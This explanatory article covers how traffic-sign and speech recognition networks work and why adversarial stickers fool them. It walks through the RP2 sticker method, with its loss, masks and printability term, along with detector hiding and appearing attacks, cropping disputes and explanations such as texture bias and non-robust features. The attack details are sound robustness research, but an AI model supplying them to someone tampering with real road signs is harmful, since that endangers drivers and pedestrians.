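# The gap between human and machine sight and hearing, and why altered road signs can fool driving systems

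## How cameras, microphones and neural networks produce a reading

Image and sound recognition systems turn the output of a camera or microphone into a label or a line of text. Cars use them to read speed limits, and phones use them to take dictation. On some standard tests these systems make fewer errors than people, but they can fail on inputs that people recognize easily, such as a stop sign with a few stickers on it or a whispered sentence. In 2013, two groups independently found a way to compute alterations that make a trained model mislabel its input, according to the US standards agency's guide *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Deliberate deception of these systems then became a research field of its own.

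Nearly all current systems of this kind are neural networks, which are programs whose numerical weights are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. A network can take only numbers as input, so a sensor must first convert a sign or sentence into numbers that keep enough information for the network to identify it correctly.

### From light to a decision about a stop sign

Traffic sign recognition uses a camera in the car to find and read road signs. The camera usually sits near the inside mirror, and the reading appears on the instrument cluster or head-up display, as Menon (2026) explains in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*.

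A camera's lens focuses light from a stop sign onto a grid of light-sensitive cells, and electronics convert the brightness at each point into whole numbers, commonly from 0 to 255. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. A frame of 720p video, a modest format, has 1,280 by 720 pixels, or about 2.8 million numbers. Very few of these come from a distant sign. In the recordings for *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a project of the chipmaker Qualcomm, a sign 200 metres away covers as little as 10 by 10 pixels.

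Most systems then split the job into finding the sign and naming it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes one such system, Edge-TSR, which runs on a small dashboard computer and takes in 30 frames a second. On every third frame, a detector, a model that finds objects in a scene, draws a box around anything that looks like a sign. Many detectors also label what they find, but this one leaves that to a separate model. The software drops boxes too small to read, widens the others by a fifth on each side and cuts out the image inside. Each cut-out goes to a classifier, a model that assigns one label to a whole image, in this case one of 41.

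The classifier first computes a raw score for each label. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into shares by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose there were only three labels, and a cut-out scored 6 for "stop", 3 for "yield" and 1 for "no entry". The share for "stop" would be e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³ + e¹), or about 0.95. Engineers call the largest share the model's confidence. The shares always add up to one, even when none of the labels fits the picture, so the confidence is not necessarily the probability that the model is right.

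A single frame rarely decides how a sign is labelled. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same physical sign, and Edge-TSR keeps the last five labels for each sign, which span roughly half a second of video, and chooses the most frequent one. Once a label has enough votes and a high enough average confidence, the software locks it, and another label can replace it only with enough votes and clearly higher confidence. On recorded drives, this voting raised the share of sign appearances that the system both found and labelled correctly from 64.75% to 75.33%.

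If a pattern on an altered sign fools the classifier from only one angle, in one frame, the other frames will probably outvote it. But if the classifier misreads a sign five times in a row, the system locks in the wrong label. Mishra and colleagues also found that adding their tracking, voting and filtering rules to a competing system lowered its accuracy from 72.90% to 66.98%, although its precision rose.

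In the last step, the car uses the label. Many cars use it only to inform the driver or to warn about speed. In an automated car, the label goes to the software that plans the car's movements. That software needs more than a correct label, because a legible stop sign may face a side street and not apply to the car. The Qualcomm system therefore also estimates whether something hides part of the sign, whether the sign is readable and whether it is relevant to the road ahead. So a car can run a stop sign because the camera delivered a bad picture, the network mislabelled a good one, or the software around the network dropped or misapplied a correct label.

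### From air pressure to text

Speech reaches a microphone as rapid changes in air pressure. A membrane moves with them and produces a varying voltage, which a converter measures at fixed intervals. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, sets the rate at 16,000 measurements, or samples, a second, so a three-second sentence becomes 48,000 numbers.

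Whisper first converts these samples into a spectrogram, a picture with time running from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and brightness showing loudness. Its software cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and calculates each window's energy in each of 80 frequency bands. The bands are narrow for low tones and wide for high ones, roughly in line with human hearing. A vowel shows up as a few horizontal stripes, and an "s" as a smear near the top. Our three-second sentence becomes an image about 300 columns wide and 80 rows high, and recognising the speech in it has a good deal in common with recognising pictures.

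The spectrogram goes into an encoder, the part of a model that turns an image or sound into numbers that the rest of the model uses. A second part, the decoder, writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the step as a formula:

pᵢ = P(yᵢ | y₍<ᵢ₎, h, c)

Here pᵢ is the set of probabilities for the next token yᵢ. It depends on the tokens already written (y₍<ᵢ₎), the encoder's output (h) and a prompt (c) that can set the task, such as transcription or translation. Because the sound is only one of three inputs, the decoder can still supply a likely word when a passing truck drowns one out. This helps if the speaker said the likely word, but otherwise it produces a fluent, plausible error.

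Multimodal models are language models that also take images, sound or video as input. An encoder commonly processes this input first, and the language model uses the encoder's output alongside the user's words.

### Training, and what a test score covers

A training program sets the weights in all these networks, mostly using labelled examples. It feeds in a picture of a stop sign, for instance, compares the network's output with the label "stop", and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this process millions of times. Developers then measure the error rate on examples they held back from training.

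The held-back examples usually come from the same collection as the rest, so they were taken in the same country with the same cameras, and the same person chose which pictures to keep. A low error rate shows that the network can handle similar examples. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *The Outline of Deception* that one early network beat people on a traffic sign benchmark. But Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) write in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* that models trained on signs from one region often fail in another. Partly for that reason, the team assembled over a million sign images in 454 categories.

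Performance can also drop after a smaller change than a move to a new country. Mishra and colleagues took three sign recognition systems that did well on still images from Indian roads at night and ran them on video, most of it from the recordings the stills came from. Frames with severe glare or blur had been left out of the stills but remained in the video. On a standard detection score out of 100, the three systems fell from 90.0 to 60.5, from 90.8 to 70.5 and from 94.5 to 65.7. One of the four videos was a separate recording with unfamiliar signs, but it supplied under a tenth of the frames and is unlikely to account for most of the drop.

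Confidence scores give little warning of errors. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on 19,610 clean sign images and tested it on signs with five levels of added rain. In the heaviest rain, it got 57.9% right, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of more than 30 percentage points.

The usual remedy is more, and more varied, data. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours (almost 78 years) of audio from the internet, whose transcripts were not guaranteed to be correct. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) attributes the model's tolerance of noise and accents to this variety. Qualcomm's sign data contains 142 million labelled objects from more than 60 countries, and the company's system, which adds laser ranging to the camera, missed only 0.49% of the signs that human annotators had marked.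 Such data makes more kinds of sign familiar to the system, but the miss rate was measured on the company's own recordings, so it is little evidence of how the system handles unfamiliar signs.

### How people see and hear

A camera records its whole frame at about the same sharpness. The human eye sees sharply only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, by the rule of thumb in *Perception and Action in Sports*. This area falls on the fovea, which takes up 1% or less of the retina but accounts for half of the visual cortex (Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz, 2022, *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*).

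People make up for this by moving their eyes. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* describes about three movements a second, separated by pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds in which people take in nearly everything they see. The blurred surroundings guide the next movement. Vater and colleagues report that drivers can notice from the corner of an eye that a sign has changed, but must look at it to tell a stop sign from a yield sign. *Systematic Observation of an Expert Driver's Gaze Strategy*, an on-road study of a single driver, found that the driver checked most road signs with a sideways glance, some from a long way off.

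What people notice also depends on what they are doing. *The spatial allocation of attention in an interactive environment* gives the example of a pedestrian who passes a speed limit sign without registering it, while a driver on the same street looks out for it. Drivers know what a stop sign is for and where one is likely to stand. If a branch covers half of a red octagon at a junction, they use that knowledge to fill in the rest. Edge-TSR's classifier receives only the octagon and a narrow margin around it, so it can't use the junction to identify the sign.

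Human hearing also benefits from having two ears. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier and slightly louder, and people can use such differences to locate a source to within a few degrees, as McCullagh, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2022) explain in *Alterations in the Sound Localization Pathway Related to Impaired Cocktail-Party Performance*. The same differences help a listener pick out one voice in a noisy room. Any two receivers together gain about 3 decibels, which doubles the strength of the voice relative to the noise, and *Noises on*, a review of how the brain handles noise, puts the benefit of two working ears well beyond that. A single microphone loses this information before any network processes the sound, so a fair comparison of people with models has to give both the same recording.

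### Altered inputs and unfamiliar ones

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it while people still read it correctly. The best-known case is a stop sign with black and white stickers that a classifier labelled as a speed limit. The alteration is called a perturbation, whether it is stickers on a sign or faint noise in a recording. Vassilev and colleagues cite the researchers Carlini and Wagner, who could slightly alter a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribed it as any text they chose.

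In a white-box attack, the attacker designs the perturbation with full knowledge of the target model. The method resembles training, except that the attacker adjusts the picture to increase the error instead of adjusting the weights to reduce it. For example, an attacker could download an open sign classifier and compute a sticker pattern from its weights.

In a transfer attack, an attacker designs a perturbation on one model and tries it on another whose inner workings are unknown, for example by printing the pattern and holding it up in front of a production car. Transfer works often enough to worry security researchers, but Ji and colleagues call it inefficient and unreliable. They add that physical perturbations have to be much larger than digital ones to keep working when the light and viewing angle change.

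Out-of-distribution inputs are unlike the data a model was trained on, and they can occur without an attacker. The separate video in the Edge-TSR tests contained such inputs. It showed familiar types of sign in unfamiliar shapes, materials and lettering, and some types that none of the 41 labels covered.

### Ordinary accuracy, distortion and attack

People who call a system "accurate" or "robust" often don't distinguish between how often it is right on ordinary inputs, on inputs distorted by rain, blur or background noise, and on inputs designed to fool it.

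The same model can perform much better under common distortions than under deliberate attacks. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tested a medical-imaging network that kept 92% of its normal performance under common distortions, but 23% and 18% under two standard attacks. A competing network kept a larger share in every condition but had started from a lower level on most of the datasets, so these percentages mean little without the starting performance. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of hardened models, has separate tables for attacks and distorted images and lists ordinary accuracy in both.

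Protecting a model against attack also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The main method is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained this way with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a test with small photographs in ten categories, the most robust model got 93.6% of unaltered images right and 75.28% of attacked ones, where the attack could shift each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of the unaltered images right. Across four such tests, adversarially trained models trailed ordinary models of the same or a similar design by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points on unaltered images.

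Training a network to resist deliberate attacks doesn't necessarily help it in bad weather either. In the heaviest rain of the sign experiment by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, the adversarially trained network scored 54.0%, slightly below the unprotected network's 57.9%. Training on realistic artificial rain raised the score to 70.2%, but the team did not test those networks against deliberate attacks.

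## Stickers on a stop sign: the 2018 experiment

Eykholt, Evtimov and seven colleagues, most of them at American universities, put computer-designed stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A classifier labelled the sign as a speed limit. The researchers posted their paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, online in 2017 and published it in 2018 at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

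Earlier attacks had mostly altered image files, in which an attacker can change any pixel. Someone who wants to fool a passing car can alter only the surface of the sign, and the alteration has to work while the background changes as the car moves. A camera may also miss faint alterations, and printers reproduce some colours badly.

Distance can also weaken an attack. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, computed perturbations for 100 photos of stop signs, printed the results on office paper and photographed them again. At half a metre, the popular detector YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered by one common method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered prints and 27% of the altered ones, so the perturbation had almost no effect. The team suggested that the camera loses the pattern's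 fine detail at a distance.

### How RP2 computes a sticker

Eykholt's team named its method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. This white-box attack starts from pictures of the sign and adjusts a perturbation, δ, step by step to make this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + averageᵢ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* )

The last part is there to fool the classifier, f. Here xᵢ is one of many pictures of the sign, and y* is the wrong label the attacker has chosen, such as "speed limit 45". The loss J measures how far the classifier's output is from that label. J is often the negative logarithm of the label's softmax share. If the share for "speed limit 45" rises from 0.05 to 0.8, the loss drops from about 3.0 to about 0.2.

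A pattern computed for a single picture would probably stop working once the car had moved a few metres. RP2 therefore averages the loss over many views of the sign, an approach called expectation over transformation ("expectation" means "average" in statistics). A pattern that works perfectly at five metres but fails at twenty can score worse than one that works fairly well at both. The researchers who introduced the approach made their views by rotating and rescaling an image on a computer. Eykholt's team also photographed real signs from various distances and angles and in different light, because simulated views can miss physical effects. Tᵢ tilts and scales the sticker to match the sign in picture i.

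M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros as large as the picture. Multiplying δ by M removes every change where the grid has a zero. The ones all lie on the sign, so the background stays unchanged, and the team could arrange them in the shape of stickers or lettering. They reasoned that people expect graffiti on road signs and ignore it. The position of the mask affected the results, so the team first computed where changes had the most effect.

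The term λ‖M·δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation, and the attacker sets λ. A higher λ gives a fainter pattern that is less likely to produce the chosen label.

NPS stands for non-printability score, which Eykholt's team took from earlier work on printed glasses frames that fooled face recognition. For each colour in the pattern, the program calculates the distance to every colour on a list of printable ones and multiplies the distances. A colour on the list has a distance of zero to itself, so its product is zero and it adds no penalty, while a colour far from anything printable adds a large penalty.

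### The laboratory and drive-by tests

The team trained two classifiers as targets for its attacks. LISA-CNN is a small four-layer network trained on the 17 most common signs in LISA, a collection of American road sign pictures. It correctly identified 91% of the pictures held back from training. GTSRB-CNN was trained on a German benchmark, but the team replaced the German stop signs with American ones because it had no German stop sign to experiment on. Its accuracy was 95.7%.

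In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They counted a picture only if the classifier had correctly labelled the clean sign from the same position, so that errors caused by a bad view were not counted as successful attacks. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car, started filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 miles an hour and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. The table gives the share of pictures in which the classifier gave the sign the wrong label the researchers had chosen.

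| Altered sign | Classifier | Chosen label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign under a poster resembling a faded stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign with stickers shaped like graffiti lettering | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | no test |
| Stop sign with black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
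| Right-turn sign under a poster with a faintly altered arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | no test |

For the right-turn sign, the team raised λ to keep the changes subtle. This may be why the classifier didn't give the label they had chosen in 4 of the 15 positions, though it still gave a wrong one.

The drive-by rates are the most relevant to a real car, because many systems take a vote over several frames. If each frame had an independent 84.8% chance of getting the wrong label, a majority of five frames would be wrong about 97% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so their errors are not independent, but voting is clearly a weak defence against a pattern that works from most positions. Requiring a minimum confidence might help more. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, LISA-CNN's confidence was only 0.37 for "speed limit 45", against 0.31 for "stop". But from 40 feet, head-on,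 the figures were 0.68 and 0.14.

### The dispute over cropped pictures

In both kinds of test, the researchers cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. Lu and colleagues, who had done the earlier work with printed signs, thought the cropping explained much of the attack's success. They ran the team's pictures and videos through two standard detectors, YOLO and the slower but more accurate Faster R-CNN. As Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) report in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, both detectors found the stop sign in every picture, and in the videos they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

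Carefully cropping the image and resizing it to a standard format puts the sign in the same place and at the same size every time. This removes much of the variation in distance and angle that the stickers were supposed to withstand. A detector has to locate the sign on its own, and its boxes are usually somewhat off-centre, so the position of the pattern changes from frame to frame. It can also use the sign's surroundings. The two classifiers worked on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which give an attacker few pixels to change, while each YOLO prediction used at least 64 by 64.

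Eykholt's team later repeated the test of the black and white stickers with looser, partly random crops. The chosen label then appeared in 70% of cases for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN, less often than in either hand-cropped test. But LISA-CNN still gave a wrong label, either the chosen one or another, in 90% of cases, and GTSRB-CNN did so in 100%.

The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Morris (2017), in *Researchers show how simple stickers could trick self driving cars*, quotes the sticker team as saying that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars". Evtimov later wrote in a comment on Shepherd's blog post *Three Paper Thursday* that the team had never claimed to fool detectors and that there was no reason to expect these stickers to do so. Lu and colleagues claimed only that no one had yet fooled a detector with a physical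 sign, not that detectors were immune.

Some systems, including the dashboard system that Mishra and colleagues describe, pass a cropped image of the sign to a separate classifier. Lu and colleagues saw no threat in an attack on a sign classifier alone, but stickers that fool only the classifier could matter in these systems if the stickers still work when the sign is loosely cropped.

### Attacks on detectors

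The first physical attacks on detectors followed within months. In December 2017, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues showed in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* that YOLO missed a stop sign with stickers on it in almost every frame until the camera was 3 to 4 feet away.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) explain the change of method in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Their version of YOLO divides a picture into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all. If even one box has a high enough probability of containing a stop sign, the detector reports the sign. The new loss is therefore the highest stop sign probability in any box, and the program lowers it while moving and resizing the sign within the scene. Outdoors, at up to 30 feet (9 metres), YOLO missed the sign in 72.5% of video frames with a poster and 63.5%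 with stickers. The poster also hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 40.2% of outdoor frames, although the team had not designed it for that detector.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended the range to 25 metres. They distinguished a hiding attack, which stops a system from detecting a real sign, from an appearing attack, which makes it detect a sign that is not there. For hiding attacks, they computed the pattern against backgrounds where stop signs normally stand, because detectors also learn an object's usual surroundings. This raised the share of frames in which the attack succeeded against a newer version of YOLO from 31% to 53%. Disturbing the network's inner layers as well as its final output raised it to 60%. For appearing attacks, they nested two patterns in one poster, one for long range and one for short.

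Averages over all frames can obscure how well an attack works at the distances that matter most. The hiding attack worked in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but in 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because the sign's image is larger up close and harder to hide. Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 metres for a car at 60 km/h on a dry road. If the detector finds the sign only at 10 metres, the car can't stop in time.

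*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) added blur and low resolution to the simulated views to imitate a camera in a moving car. It targeted a detector trained on Chinese signs, and the team filmed altered 40 km/h signs from a vehicle travelling at 20 to 30 km/h. The hiding attack succeeded in 96% of frames and an attack that turned the 40 into a 60 succeeded in 93%, but an appearing attack succeeded in only 60%.

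How well the attacks worked on other detectors depended heavily on their goal. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the pattern that hid a sign worked on four other detectors in 71% to 98% of frames. The pattern that made a 40 sign read as 60 worked in 59% of frames on one of them and in none on another. The researchers' explanation is that hiding a sign only requires removing its recognisable features, while getting it mistaken for a particular sign also requires imitating that sign's features. The team also briefly tried two of its attacks on a 2021 production car, which failed to display the correct limit. The success rates, however, all come from phone videos that the researchers ran through research models, so they don't show what a car would have done.

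### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Later work has tried to make the patterns harder to notice. Ji and colleagues confined theirs to a thin ring along the edge of the sign, which covers less than a tenth of the picture on average and leaves the number or symbol clear. Their program also keeps the ring's colour within 12 units of the sign's on a standard scale of colour difference. People can easily see differences above 10, so the ring is discreet but not invisible. In altered image files, the attack reached peak success rates of 80% to 92% against four classifiers. For the physical test, the team printed signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone and cropped the photos before classification. The 2017 objection therefore applies to these results too.

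RP2 is still used to test defences. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test with printed patches covering about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. Four classifiers, all more modern than LISA-CNN, each labelled photos taken from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. They got 6 of the 16 cases right. After training with a new defence that uses a model of images and text, the same four designs got 12 right. Sixteen cases are too few for a precise estimate. The patches were also a transfer attack, so an attacker with direct access to the defended classifiers might do better.

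### Optimised patterns and ordinary marks

Any sticker covers part of a sign, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the computed pattern was responsible. Eykholt's team compared its altered signs with clean ones, which doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the sign. The wrong labels are some evidence that the pattern mattered. Random stickers might well cause errors, but they would be unlikely to keep producing the one label the team had picked in advance as the viewing position changed.

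A plain sticker of the same size makes a better comparison. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, used a model car with a front camera and a small version of YOLO on board. They put three computed patches on a stop sign in turn, then plain white and black squares, and recorded the detector's confidence for 15 seconds while the car and sign stood still. Confidence for the clean sign ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, depending on distance. The table shows how much each kind of patch changed that confidence.

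| Patch size and distance | White square | Black square | Three computed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.30 m | +0.022 | +0.001 | −0.128 to −0.223 |
| Large, 0.30 m | −0.270 | −0.232 | −0.323 to −0.359 |
| Large, 0.60 m | −0.060 | −0.146 | −0.041 to −0.106 |
| Large, 0.90 m | −0.088 | −0.019 | −0.004 to −0.013 |

The small patches at close range give the clearest evidence that the computed pattern itself lowers the detector's confidence, because plain squares of that size had almost no effect. With large patches, most of the drop at 0.30 metres came from covering the sign. At 0.60 metres the black square lowered confidence more than any computed patch, and at 0.90 metres the white square did. Lower confidence doesn't necessarily make the detector miss the sign.

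*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a much sharper contrast in a test with a pedestrian, filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when they had a blank sheet of paper on their chest, but missed them completely when a sheet of the same size carried a computed pattern.

Plain marks can also fool a weak classifier if someone chooses their position well. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, tested LISA-CNN, the network from the 2018 experiment, on Street View pictures of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign. They digitally added black or white rectangles and searched for positions that would fool the network on all three. With one or two rectangles in the best positions, the network mislabelled the signs in all but two cases, most often as a pedestrian crossing.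 Part of the success in 2018 may therefore be due to this network's fragility. But the search optimised the positions, which a vandal or a splash of mud would hit only by chance. Plain rectangles also poorly represent dirt, rust and real graffiti, which spread unevenly over a sign.

An attacker who only wants cars to miss a stop sign could remove it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that detectors already miss some undamaged signs, and that a self-driving car has to cope safely even when a stop sign is missing. These points apply more to attacks that hide a sign than to attacks that give it a chosen label. If the system labels a stop sign "speed limit 45", the planning software gets a false speed limit as well as missing the instruction to stop.

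## Why networks respond to marks that people ignore

RP2, the method behind the stop sign stickers, grew out of research on much fainter alterations. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choice. They found one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. People could hardly see the changes in photographs, yet a network called AlexNet labelled a series of altered photos "ostrich".

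Tests with handwritten digits showed that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, changes computed to fool the network, with a typical size of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a typical size of 1, some sixteen times larger, made the digits barely legible to people, but accuracy was still 51%. Many of the altered digits also fooled networks with a different design, although the rate varied from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

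### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks can be fooled because they behave too much like a simple weighted sum. Some researchers had suspected nearly the opposite, that networks were too irregular, with small pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones.

Suppose a classifier computes the score for a label by multiplying each input number by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker may shift each input by a small amount, ε. To raise the score the most, the attacker increases every input that has a positive weight and decreases every input that has a negative one, so that every shift adds to the score. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by ε × m × n. The same small shift per pixel therefore has a larger total effect in a picture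 with more pixels.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains about 150,000 numbers. In this example, each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker shifts each number by 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps.

Shifts aligned with the weights: 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15

Random shifts: √150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04

The random shifts have so little effect because about half of them raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs instead of the number itself, and that square root is about 387 here.

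A change of 15 points has a large effect once softmax turns scores into shares. If there are two labels and "speed limit" trails "stop" by 5 points, the share for "speed limit" is 0.7%. Adding 15 points to its score raises that share above 99.99%, while the random shifts would leave it at about 0.7%.

Real networks have many layers rather than one weighted sum, but engineers build them largely from parts that respond almost linearly, because this makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore predicted that an attack designed for a linear model would also work on these networks. Their fast gradient sign method calculates once how the loss depends on each input, then shifts every input by ε in the direction that increases the loss. On handwritten digits, this single step made one network mislabel 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people could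 still read the digits easily.

By 2016 the linear account had become the generally accepted explanation, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), which proposed a rival one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account's assumption directly. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and if the account is right, an image and its altered version should lie on the same piece. The paper found that they did not, and that the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This rules out the strict version of the account. The effects of many small shifts may still roughly add up if the pieces between the two images slope in similar directions, which would explain why such a crude attack works so well.

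Unlike faint noise, a sticker changes a small part of the picture by a large amount, and people can easily see it. In the example above, a sticker on 5% of the picture covers 7,500 inputs. To move the score by 15, it has to shift each of them by 0.2, twenty times as much as the faint noise. A calculation that assumes small changes is a poor guide to how a network responds to such a large one. The response to a sticker depends more on which local patterns the network uses to tell objects apart.

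### Texture and shape

Shape is the most important cue people use to recognize objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 of these to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern that limited further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

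When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks' figures ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with 22.1% for the widely used ResNet-50. Some pictures were hard for both people and networks, so a substantial number of answers matched neither cue, and the percentages exclude those answers. The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and outline drawings, but this is weaker evidence because they had trained on photographs and might have failed on any unfamiliar kind of picture.

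Texture is often enough to do well on ImageNet. One modified network used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they were arranged, yet its top five labels included the right one for 70.0% of the pictures. Training rewards correct labels, so it does little to make a network learn outlines if fur and feathers already identify most animals.

To test this explanation, the team repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The small-patch network's score fell to 10.0% when it was trained and tested on these pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them followed shape in 81% of the conflict decisions. The preference for texture therefore came mainly from the training pictures, not the network's design. Training on the repainted pictures alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs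 from 76.13% to 60.18%, but training on both kinds and finishing with ordinary ones brought it to 76.72%.

Large models have since come to rely more on shape, even without training on repainted pictures. In 2023, Google researchers reported that ViT-22B, an image network with 22 billion weights, followed shape in 87% of decisions where shape and texture conflicted, which is still less often than people do.

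A reliance on local texture would help explain why a small patch can affect a network's answer more than a stop sign's octagonal outline does, although Geirhos and colleagues did not test stickers. Relying on shape would not solve the problem for every sign, because 40 and 60 speed limit signs have the same outline and a classifier has to tell them apart by the small marks inside it.

### Useful cues that people cannot see

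Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also learn cues that, unlike texture, are invisible to people but do help predict the label.

In their terms, a feature f is any number computed from an image x, such as how furry it looks. With only two possible labels, y = +1 or −1, the feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

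average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has applied the worst perturbation δ within an allowed size:

average of [ minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary images, but a small change to the image can make that feature point to the wrong class. Ordinary training selects features only by how much they help on ordinary images, so the network learns to use both robust and non-robust ones.

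The team built two training sets to separate them. For the first, they adjusted unrelated images until each produced nearly the same values as a real training image in the last inner layer of a network hardened by adversarial training. The adjusted images kept mainly the features that the hardened network used. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way was fairly resistant to attack. The team built the second set the same way but with an ordinary network, and a new network trained on that set was accurate but had almost no resistance.

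For the second sort, the team slightly altered each image until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored it under that label. A picture that people would still call a dog might be labelled "cat". The team trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on normal, correctly labelled ones.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test | Reduced ImageNet test |
|---|---|---|
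| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same wrong label for the whole category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The networks in the last row scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, even though every visible cue in their training set pointed to the wrong answer. If all dogs carry the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will mislabel every dog in the test. The networks could only have reached that score by learning something true about cats from perturbations that people can barely see.

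This also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile cues, so a perturbation that reverses a cue in one often reverses it in another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on five network designs. The designs that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by perturbations computed on a ResNet-50.

### Replies and rival explanations

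Other researchers soon showed that the account was incomplete. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and could not be used to train a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist and that non-robust features need not be the only cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights, and argues that researchers should treat them separately. The distinction matters for transfer attacks, which need weaknesses that several networks share.

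Gabriel Goh raised a different objection, that the perturbations might carry faint traces of ordinary, visible features. He found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. It can't easily explain the result with one fixed wrong label per category, because a network relying on the visible features there would learn the wrong answers.

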